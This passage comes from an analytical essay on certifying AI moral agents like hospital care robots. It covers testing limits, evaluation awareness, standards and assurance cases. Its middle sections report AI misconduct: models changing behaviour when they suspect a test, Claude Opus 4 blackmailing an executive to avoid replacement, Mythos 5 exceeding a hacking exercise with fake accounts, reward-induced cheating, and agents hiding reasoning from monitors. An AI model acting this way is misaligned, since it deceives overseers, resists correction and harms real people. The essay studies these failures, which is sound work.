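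The available tests are far from a random sample of hospital work. Disputes posted on Reddit, letters to a newspaper and trolley problems are useful, but nobody knows how a model's error rate on them relates to its error rate with patients. Intel and IBM had the same difficulty estimating how often the Pentium's division flaw would affect users, but they at least agreed on which answers were wrong.

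#### Experts who disagree

Finally, somebody has to decide that all 10,000 answers were right. Suppose one panel of ethicists wrote the answer key, and a second, equally qualified panel would have answered 5% of the cases differently. By the second panel's standards, the model with the perfect score made 500 errors, and at that rate it would make 50,000 a day, a figure that more testing won't reduce.

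The Andersons' early program MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist who gave a definite answer for each case. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the opinions of whoever had trained it.

A supplier could drop every case on which the panels differ. The score would then be meaningful for the remaining cases, but it would not show how the machine handles the disputed ones, where a patient is most likely to feel wronged.

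Marking also takes a lot of work, so suppliers will want an AI to do it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that an AI fit to mark moral answers would need the same competence that the test is supposed to establish. The paper proposes checking instead whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after changes that shouldn't matter. This check doesn't require an answer key for each case, but a model that always overlooked the same feature would pass.

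Some failures, such as leaving a patient on the floor, are easy to recognise without an answer key or a panel. Testing for such failures can give a hospital good reason to reject a machine, but a perfect score is a much weaker reason to accept one, especially because some models can detect when they are being tested.

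## Making sure the system tested is the system in use

A certificate based on testing is useful only if the machine behaves the same way in service as it did in the tests. This was a safe assumption for the Pentium, because a chip computes the same function whether or not it is being tested. The assumption can fail for an artificial moral agent if the machine behaves differently when it is being tested, if somebody changes it afterwards, or if the hospital uses it in a setting that the test did not cover.

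### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets federal emission standards, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator. Volkswagen's diesel cars had these certificates, but their software detected official emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Software can easily recognise such a test because the wheels turn on a laboratory's rollers for many minutes while nobody touches the steering wheel.

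In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had a second engine calibration, which DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes as "intended to run only during certification testing". The first official notice covered about 482,000 cars. Including the company's larger diesels, which emitted up to nine times the limit, about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 were affected. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

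The laboratory's measurements were accurate, but each clean result was evidence only about cars in a laboratory. More of these tests would have made the regulator more confident in a false conclusion. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*, published by NACS, a trade association of convenience stores, reports that regulators found the software after an independent analysis. Researchers had put portable instruments in the cars and measured the exhaust on the road. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software from then on.

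People wrote Volkswagen's software to behave differently during emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and for whoever had ordered it. But a language model can come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it may be in a test. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Some of the text that models learn from describes how people test AI, and test cases often look artificial. For example, a case might describe a patient who refuses a drug, with every relevant fact in one paragraph and nothing else happening on the ward. Developers also grade models' answers during training, which may teach a model to expect grading.

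Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation, lasting many months, in which an early version of the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but when Anthropic used a tool that describes a network's internal activity in English, one description was "reward-model scoring example".

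How often a model mentions that it might be in a test is a poor guide to how well it can recognise one. In 2025 tests that let models reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 36% of cases, while an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, did so in 17%. Yet when the testers asked the models directly, Opus was slightly better at telling the tests from records of real use.

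The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model didn't necessarily believe this, and the figure doesn't show what it did as a result.

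Developers and testers admit that their conclusions are weaker if a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 says that an alignment assessment is valuable only if it reliably indicates how the model will behave where it matters, and that a sufficiently clever model might fool the assessors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its work on an earlier model, AISI warned that models which recognise a test may change their behaviour "and thereby undermine the reliability of our results".

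### Suspicion and changed behaviour

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm by itself. A nurse may know that an inspector is on the ward and still treat her patients as she always does. An assessor needs the model to behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic also asks for this in its written principles for Claude.

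A made-up example shows how much depends on it. Suppose a care robot wrongly overrides a patient in 1 in 1,000 decisions when it suspects a test, and in 1 in 20 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured error rate is

0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of its decisions on the ward, the rate there is

0.10 × 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 4.5%

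That is 15 times as high as the test indicated. But the two results would match if the robot made errors equally often whether or not it suspected a test, or if it suspected a test as often on the ward as in the laboratory. So we can't work out from AISI's 96% alone how far off a test result is. We would also need a similar figure from real use and a measurement of how suspicion changes behaviour.

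Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects behavior. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. By cheema's account, it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But a robot that became more careful would score the same as one that became more reckless, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or by how much.

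In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it stated that its situation was real. Anthropic put the model in a fictional company where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. However, something else about the runs could have influenced both the statement and the blackmail. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, mentions a simpler experiment in which OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once the company told them that a monitor was watching.

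Researchers can also find a pattern of activity inside the network that goes with being tested, weaken it, and see whether the model's conduct changes. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, when Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but the effect on deception was limited. With the later Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models. This is the best evidence that awareness of a test can improve a model's conduct, although weakening one pattern may disturb others.

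#### When a model takes real people for a simulation

A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation isn't real. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5.1 found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the setting as fake and the model then took an unauthorised action. This can cause harm when a model mistakes a real setting for a fake one.

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

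Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. A mistaken belief does not fully explain its conduct, because it also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice for a hospital, where a robot that mistreats patients it believes are probably simulated would endanger real ones.

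According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognizing the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on recognizing the test may not.

### Changes after the test

American aviation rules treat a change to an approved aircraft as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the manufacturer has to show that the changed design complies. If a change is significant, the parts it affects must normally meet current standards, not just those in force when the regulator first approved the aircraft. An extensive enough redesign needs a new type certificate. The system is fallible, and the 737 MAX was an approved change to a 1960s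 design, but the rules make clear which changes require new evidence.

Engineers use the links between flight software's code and its requirements to work out which tests to repeat after a change. A neural network has no such links. Developers often fine-tune a tested model, which means training it further on new examples. This can alter numbers throughout the network, and nobody can then identify which moral judgements have stayed the same.

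Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on others. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials in some computer tasks, and the model began to cheat in related ways on tasks where cheating had not been rewarded. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model expressed alarming views, such as that AI should enslave humans, in about a fifth of its answers to a set of unrelated questions. A hospital that fine-tuned its robot to write better nursing notes therefore could not assume that the robot still handled refusals as before.

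Every update also resets the count of successful tests. If a supplier's model must handle 3 million test dilemmas without error to support the supplier's claim, and the model is updated every month, the supplier has to run 100,000 tests a day to finish before the next update.

Before release, outside testers may examine a different version from the one customers get. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its summary for Mythos 5.2 on an early version and on observations from 23 September, about seven weeks before the release. For Mythos Preview, *cyber lack of security and ai governance* notes a substantial gap in abilities between the early version that AISI first reviewed and the final one.

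#### Same model, different system

A supplier can change how a model behaves without changing its numbers. A *system prompt* is the instructions that the company using a model gives it before a conversation begins. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions from Anthropic's own website. Other system prompts led it to assert things it had identified as false in its reasoning, such as that the moon landing was faked. Since models' moral verdicts vary even with the wording of a question, a hospital that rewrites its robot's instructions should treat this as a change to the robot.

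The model named on the label may not even be the one that answers. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safety filters, which pass some requests to an older model. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model read during coding tasks:

| Which model answered | Share of requests | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, the older model | 95% | 9.77% |
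| Claude Fable 5.1 itself | 5% | None of 369 |

Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have made the product seem much safer than it was. The filters react unusually often to coding, and in a similar test of general computer use they passed on only 10% of requests. Anthropic deserves credit for testing the combination, but its alignment assessment centres on the model rather than the apps people use.

Testers can also get the settings wrong. Gray Swan, which supplied the attacks, found that some earlier results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had reasoned before answering. A default setting had changed for the newer models, and the testers had not set it explicitly.

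A hospital can avoid some of this by insisting on a fixed version and a list of everything that affects its decisions, including the instructions, settings, filters and any substitute models. The supplier would then have to announce changes and repeat the tests. But a fixed version keeps its known faults until somebody approves a repair.

### Changes of setting

A machine can become less reliable when its surroundings change, even if the machine itself stays the same. Suppose a care robot misjudges 0.1% of refusals by clear-headed patients and 10% of refusals by confused ones. On a ward where 1% of refusals come from confused patients, it misjudges about 0.2% of all refusals. If the hospital moves it to a dementia ward where 60% of refusals come from confused patients, it misjudges about 6%, which is 30 times the earlier rate.

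Engineers deal with this by specifying the conditions in which a machine may operate, which makers of driverless cars call the *operational design domain*. It might allow a car to drive on mapped city streets below 60 kilometres an hour, but not in snow. Testers use the domain to decide which conditions to cover, and the operator uses it to recognise when the test results no longer apply. The car also needs to detect when it is leaving the domain and respond safely, such as by pulling over.

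General-purpose assistants have no comparable boundary. Their makers sell them for almost any task people can describe, and users may change the subject mid-conversation. Testers can't take a fair sample of the settings in which the assistants will be used, because nobody can list them all. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit covers very long tasks and interactions among several AI agents relatively thinly, and that the model's output quality varies by language.

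A hospital could limit the robot to, for example, handling routine medicines for adults on two wards, in languages the supplier has tested, and have it pass everything else to a nurse. This is a form of the restriction that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend. It works only if the robot can tell when a case falls outside those limits. A thermometer and a camera can help a car detect snow, but a patient may become confused halfway through a conversation without any obvious sign.

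### More realistic tests, internal states and samples of real use

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating because portable instruments can measure exhaust anywhere. For a care robot, testers could build cases from records of real shifts, including the interruptions and irrelevant details. They could also run each case twice, with and without signs of a test, and compare what the robot does. As with changing a pedestrian's age to test a driverless car, testers can detect a difference without agreeing on the right answer. But they have to guess which details the model associates with tests.

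Ethics also limits how realistic a test can be. A hospital can't leave a patient on the floor to see whether the robot helps her. AISI's hacking exercise was realistic enough to affect people who had nothing to do with it, and the institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

Examining a model's internal states may reveal a suspicion that the model never puts into words, but the results are hard to interpret. Anthropic's descriptions of internal activity in Mythos 5.1 came from an early version, and mostly from conversations that the company's monitoring had already flagged, so they can't show how common each behaviour is. Another trained network wrote the descriptions, and there are no known correct descriptions to compare them with. Even a correct description may not show that the suspicion caused the action.

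The third remedy, sampling real use, avoids the question of whether a test is realistic. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models, and found Mythos 5.1 getting around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Among a million decisions a day, 0.01% would still be 100. Sampling also depends on someone recognising the bad decisions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

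Even a large search of the records can miss things. In 2026, Anthropic learned that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It could at least search for web addresses, which a computer can pick out automatically. A hospital looking for patients whom its robot had wrongly overridden would have nothing so definite to search for, and it would find each case only after the patient had been wronged.

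## Certifying a machine against an ethics standard

Few hospitals could check a supplier's proofs and test records themselves, so most would rather buy a robot that an authorised body has certified. But a certificate would show only that the robot meets a particular standard, and most standards that mention ethics set no requirements for the machine's moral decisions.

### Products, processes and organisations

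A standard can apply to a product, to the way people make it, or to the organisation that makes it. A laboratory testing the hospital pill dispenser against a product standard might refuse a dose twice and time how long the machine takes to alert a nurse. Under a process standard, an inspector would check that the makers wrote down their requirements, tested each one and had someone else review the results. Under a standard for organisations, an auditor would check whether the company trains its staff, assigns responsibility and follows up complaints.

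| Certificate for | What a buyer can believe | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A product | The tested version met the listed requirements in the test conditions | The requirements are wrong or incomplete |
| A process | The makers took the required steps and recorded them | The steps led to a bad decision |
| An organisation | The company has a system for managing its work, and was using it when the auditor looked | This particular product is poor |

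Buyers should also ask who issued the document. Many products carry the European CE mark only because their maker declared that they comply, without any outside body examining them.

### Standards for ethical design

BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in 2016 and revised in 2023, is a guide to identifying how a robot might wrong people. It adapts ordinary safety assessment. Designers list ethical hazards, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, reduce it, and check that this worked. Harm includes psychological harm and damage to society or the environment. The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards, among them deception, loss of privacy, addiction and lost jobs.

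A lonely patient might come to believe that her care robot is fond of her. A designer using BS 8611 would record this deception as a hazard, perhaps make the robot's voice less affectionate, and then ask patients what they think the robot feels. This is useful, but BS 8611 is only a guide, so nobody can properly claim that a product complies with it. A hospital should be suspicious of a robot sold as "BS 8611 certified".

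The IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, publishes a series of ethics standards. IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for turning people's values into engineering requirements:

1. Developers describe how people will use the system and whom it will affect.
2. They ask those people what matters to them, and consider the system's consequences, the duties it touches and its effects on character.
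3. They rank the resulting values, with the agreement of senior managers.
4. They turn each value into requirements that engineers can design for and check.
5. They keep records so that others can trace each requirement back to a value.

Patients might say that a care robot should respect their dignity. The developers could turn this into a requirement that the robot never discuss medicines while a visitor is in the room, and a tester could check it by sending in a visitor. But IEEE 7000 lets the organisation choose and rank the values. Two suppliers could both follow its process perfectly, yet one might rank safety first and have its robot call a nurse after every refusal, while the other ranks autonomy first and has its robot stay silent.

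IEEE 7001 (2021) comes closer to a product standard, because it defines levels of transparency that a tester can check. It has separate scales for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, since each group needs different information. For users the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example situations |
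| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the robot has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, to what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs |

Level 4 is particularly helpful to an assessor. She can ask the robot what it would do if a patient refused twice, then stage two refusals and check whether it does that. She can find a mismatch without knowing the right decision. Level 3 is harder to check in a language model because the model's justification may differ from the reasoning behind its decision, as Henselmans and colleagues found. A transparent robot can still make wrong decisions. Transparency would still have helped the sub-postmasters, who could not find out why Horizon's figures differed from theirs.

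### The EU AI Act

The BSI and IEEE standards are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is law. Its strictest duties for products on sale apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

The classification depends on how the machine is used and the dangers of that use, not on whether it makes moral decisions. The list includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, so it probably covers Corti, the program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and leaves the decision to a person. It would not normally cover a chatbot that gives adults moral advice.

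Suppliers of high-risk systems have to meet requirements on:

- **Risk:** identify and reduce the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- **Data:** examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination.
- **Records:** keep technical documentation and have the system log events automatically.
- **Information:** tell the buyer what the system can do and where it is unreliable.
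- **Human oversight:** let a person understand, override and stop the system, and help her stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- **Performance:** make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure.

The duty to manage risk comes closest to moral judgement. A robot that overrode competent patients would endanger their rights, so its supplier would have to consider that risk and reduce it. But the supplier need only bring the remaining risk down to a level "judged to be acceptable", and at first it makes that judgement itself. For most high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, the supplier also does the whole conformity assessment. An outside body is more often involved when the AI is part of a product such as a medical device.

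#### Dates and gaps

None of these duties binds suppliers yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

The same amendment made it less certain which rules apply to a care robot. The AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's machinery regulation, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission can instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules. A robot that counts as a medical device would stay under the Act, though the Commission may limit the Act where medical-device law already has similar requirements. A robot that only fetches and lifts things may count just as machinery.

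In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the Commission has until August 2028 to write the machinery requirements. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no record. Manufacturers could follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

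#### The supporting standards

The Act's requirements are broad, so suppliers need technical standards that specify what "suitably accurate" means in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that suppliers who follow a European standard get a "presumption of conformity" if the Commission finds that the standard reflects the law accurately and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that these suppliers meet the requirements the standard covers.

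In July, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced the first such standard, EN 18286, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. EN 18286 sets requirements for a supplier's quality management system, so it is a standard for organisations. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is of the same type. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists leadership, planning, operation and continual improvement among the areas it covers. A hospital whose supplier cites either standard learns something about how the supplier is run but very little about the robot.

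*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which the two bodies can skip the final vote on an AI standard if the earlier consultation goes well, and leave any comments from that consultation for the next version. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about its institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters more for ethics standards than for standards on plugs and sockets, because a fair procedure is much of what a standard can offer people who disagree about what is right.

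### Outside auditors for AI companies

The United States is also turning to checks on companies. Six companies there have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is about rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. A hospital whose robot runs on one of these companies' models could benefit from such an audit. An auditor might confirm that the company ran the tests it reported and that nobody can change a released model without leaving a record. But the audit would cover the company's practices, and a well-run company can still supply a model that misjudges a patient's refusal.

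The auditor may also lack independence, since a company that hires her can replace her. She faces less commercial pressure than the Boeing employees who approved much of the 737 MAX, but she still faces some if she depends on the company for her fee.

### Aviation's attempt

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in trying to write ethics into technical rules. The AI Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law, but aviation law must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA is therefore drafting its own version of those requirements in a formal rule proposal and a series of non-binding concept papers that explore what later rules might require.

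| Document | Published | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, explicitly not definitive |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General rules on AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's replies still awaited in September |
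| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

The publication dates come from an EASA (2026) paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by the journalist Matt Ryan (2026), describes the situation in September. Nobody can yet certify an aircraft system under the general rules, because a second proposal has yet to apply them to particular areas such as flight operations.

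#### Levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much people hand over to it. The examples in the last column apply its levels to a hospital.

| Level | What the AI does | Hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Logs how often patients refuse medicine |
| 1 | Helps a person to perceive, understand or decide | Tells the nurse about a refusal and suggests a response |
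| 2 | Decides and acts automatically while a person oversees it | Starts to call a doctor, and the nurse can cancel |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Decides alone at night whether to wake anyone |

Level 3 is divided into 3A, where a person can still override the system, and 3B, where nobody can. An artificial moral agent acts without a person deciding each case, so it belongs at Level 2 or 3. The formal proposal goes no higher than Level 2, and only the draft concept paper covers machines that act alone. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flight school reports that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B before 2050.

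The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go more slowly still. In the same article, it argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that might seem to give AI even limited authority. EASA's proposal does restrict how critical an AI system's function may be, at least at first, and it does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers have to retrain a system elsewhere and introduce the new version through a controlled change, which makes it much easier to know that the system in use is the one that passed.

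#### Learning assurance

Because engineers cannot trace a neural network's parts to individual requirements, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which shifts much of the checking to the data. Developers define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training data represent those conditions, and estimate how well the system's test results will carry over to new cases. They must also show that the system remains stable in rare and extreme cases.

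*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that tests alone cannot meet these objectives, since no finite set of tests covers every possible input. Researchers have therefore tried to prove properties of networks directly. They used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. This was feasible because the networks were small and took in only a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. A machine making ethical decisions may have to judge whether a frightened patient means her refusal, and no one has a short list of numbers that captures that.

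The draft Issue 03 also introduces a "net safety benefit", according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary. If an AI system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the level of assurance required of it by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable for accidents, which everyone wants to reduce, but it would be harder to defend for a care robot. A supplier could argue that its robot prevents so many missed doses that its treatment of refusals needs less scrutiny, and a patient whose refusal it ignored would have good reason to object.

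#### The ethics-based assessment

EASA took its ethics objectives from a checklist by the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose idea of trustworthy AI Mark Ryan criticised. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the checklist as a voluntary self-assessment tool. In Issue 02, EASA turned it into objectives for anyone seeking approval, including protecting personal data, telling users that they are dealing with AI, analysing the AI's effect on the environment, and identifying the new skills people would need.

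Waller, in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, an EASA presentation, summarises the ethical assessment planned for the new rules. Applicants would have to ensure that:

- **Unfair bias:** operating the system does not create or reinforce it.
- **Attachment and manipulation:** a Level 2 system carries no risk of creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating its user.
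- **Social acceptability:** a Level 2 system, and the plan for using it, have no socially unacceptable characteristics.

EASA's objective on bias seems to have become broader. In Issue 02 it applied only to bias that could affect performance and safety. Waller's summary in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* does not mention that limit. Issue 02 also covered overreliance in its ethics part, where EASA defined it by whether users could still oversee the system and asked for tests of whether they could. Waller shows overreliance moving to the rules on human factors.

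These objectives govern how an AI system affects the people around it, but they do not require anyone to show that it makes the right moral decisions. A care robot could treat all patients alike, inspire no affection, manipulate nobody and be acceptable to the public, yet still call the nurse at the wrong times. If it misjudged every patient's refusals equally often, it would still meet the objective on bias.

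Social acceptability comes closest to an ethics standard. Dennis and colleagues programmed an uncrewed aircraft with a ranking of moral principles, and the public might well find some rankings unacceptable, such as one that put property above people. But an applicant could remove such obvious faults and still have no evidence that the aircraft chooses well between landing in a busy field and landing on a public road.

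The objectives are also hard to transfer to other fields. EASA considers an aviation system unacceptable if it could create attachment. In a care home, some attachment to a robot may comfort a patient or persuade her to take her medicine, and whether that is kindness or manipulation is itself a moral dispute.

#### The survey of aviation professionals

EASA also surveyed aviation professionals about AI. In *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), 231 respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7 for each of eight hypothetical cases. EASA called the average of the three ratings its "ethics-based assessment".

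The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the middle of the scale. Trust was lowest, at 4.28, and comfort highest, at 4.58.

| Case | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Allocating airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
| Working in a team with AI | 4.71 |
| Assigning crew to flights, using personal data | 4.56 |
| Starting a go-around (abandoning a landing) automatically | 4.46 |
| Recognising speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
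| Helping to decide whether an aircraft is airworthy | 4.36 |
| Monitoring a pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.18 |

The eighth case, in which AI takes over an air traffic controller's role and the controller's skills fade, had the lowest rating, with a comfort score of 3.62.

Of the 231 respondents to EASA's survey, 171 (74%) found at least one case unacceptable, although the executive summary gives the share as two thirds. At least 80% wanted regulation in each of the six cases where EASA asked about it. One respondent suggested regulating AI like people, since neither is fully predictable.

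The survey is useful to EASA as a record of what worries the industry, but it is weak evidence about ethics. Its ratings measure how much respondents trusted each system, not whether that trust was warranted. Respondents gave the highest rating to a system that the case described as potentially biased, and the two lowest to systems that replaced or monitored their own colleagues. They may have been more comfortable when the risk fell on somebody else. The sample was also narrow. EASA recruited partly through its own AI community, about four in five respondents were men, and the survey did not include passengers, although EASA planned a second one for the public.

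Berlenga states that the study treats AI systems as tools and does not examine "the ethics of the AI itself as an artificial moral agent". Citing EASA's work as a way to certify moral judgement therefore goes beyond what EASA claims.

### An assurance case for a care robot

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers write them for railways, nuclear plants and oil platforms. They start with a main claim, break it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attach evidence to each. In 2023 Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York proposed a version for ethics, built on the principles of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and treating people justly.

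A hospital's main claim might be that, on two named wards, its robot responds acceptably when patients refuse medicine. An invented case for it could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital chose its rules fairly | Committee minutes, published rules, replies to patients' objections | Good |
| 2. The robot's decision program follows the rules | A model checker's proof | Good, if the program receives correct facts |
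| 3. The robot correctly judges whether a patient is competent | 300 refusals by confused patients, all judged as doctors judged them | Partial: the error rate could still be 1% |
| 4. The robot on the ward is the one the hospital tested | Fixed version and settings, log of changes | Good |
| 5. Where the rules don't settle a case, the robot decides acceptably | A high score on moral dilemmas, an IEEE 7000 certificate | Very little |

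Claim 5 lacks evidence because there is no agreed way to mark the robot's answers in unsettled cases. Adding more dilemmas or another certificate would not provide one. Here, a reader can see which claim the test score and the certificate are meant to support and how badly they support it, whereas in a brochure they would look like support for the whole robot.

The hospital can respond by having the robot pass every unsettled case to a nurse. Claim 5 then becomes "the robot recognises cases that the rules don't settle". Testers can check this by collecting cases on which the ethics committee split and counting how many the robot passes on. Disagreement among experts left the original claim without a reliable answer key, but here it identifies the cases the robot should pass on. The change gives nurses more work, and they may also get into the habit of accepting whatever the robot seems to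 favour.

Even a complete argument leaves more doubt than any one of its claims. If the hospital is 95% confident in each of five claims, its confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because the five 5% doubts may add up to 25%. If the claims are independent, its confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

People can also use assurance cases to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. A hospital should therefore have someone try to refute its case, preferably someone who gains nothing if the robot is used.

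### Whether a good process can vouch for moral judgement

Critics worry that process certificates make unproved judgement look proven. A patient who sees "ethically certified" on a robot is unlikely to ask whether the certificate covers the robot's decisions or only the process used to design it. People already defer to machines too readily, like the students who followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" they had just watched fail. A careful process also does not prevent a bad result. Dennis and Fisher's smart home left its occupants in the fire even though it used values that sensible people could have agreed on and recorded.

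Defenders can reply that regulators also certify flight software largely by process, under DO-178C, because no practical amount of testing could show that the software meets its safety target. Passengers are still right to trust that software. If evidence about process is good enough for an airliner carrying 300 people, it seems odd to reject it for a robot that hands out pills.

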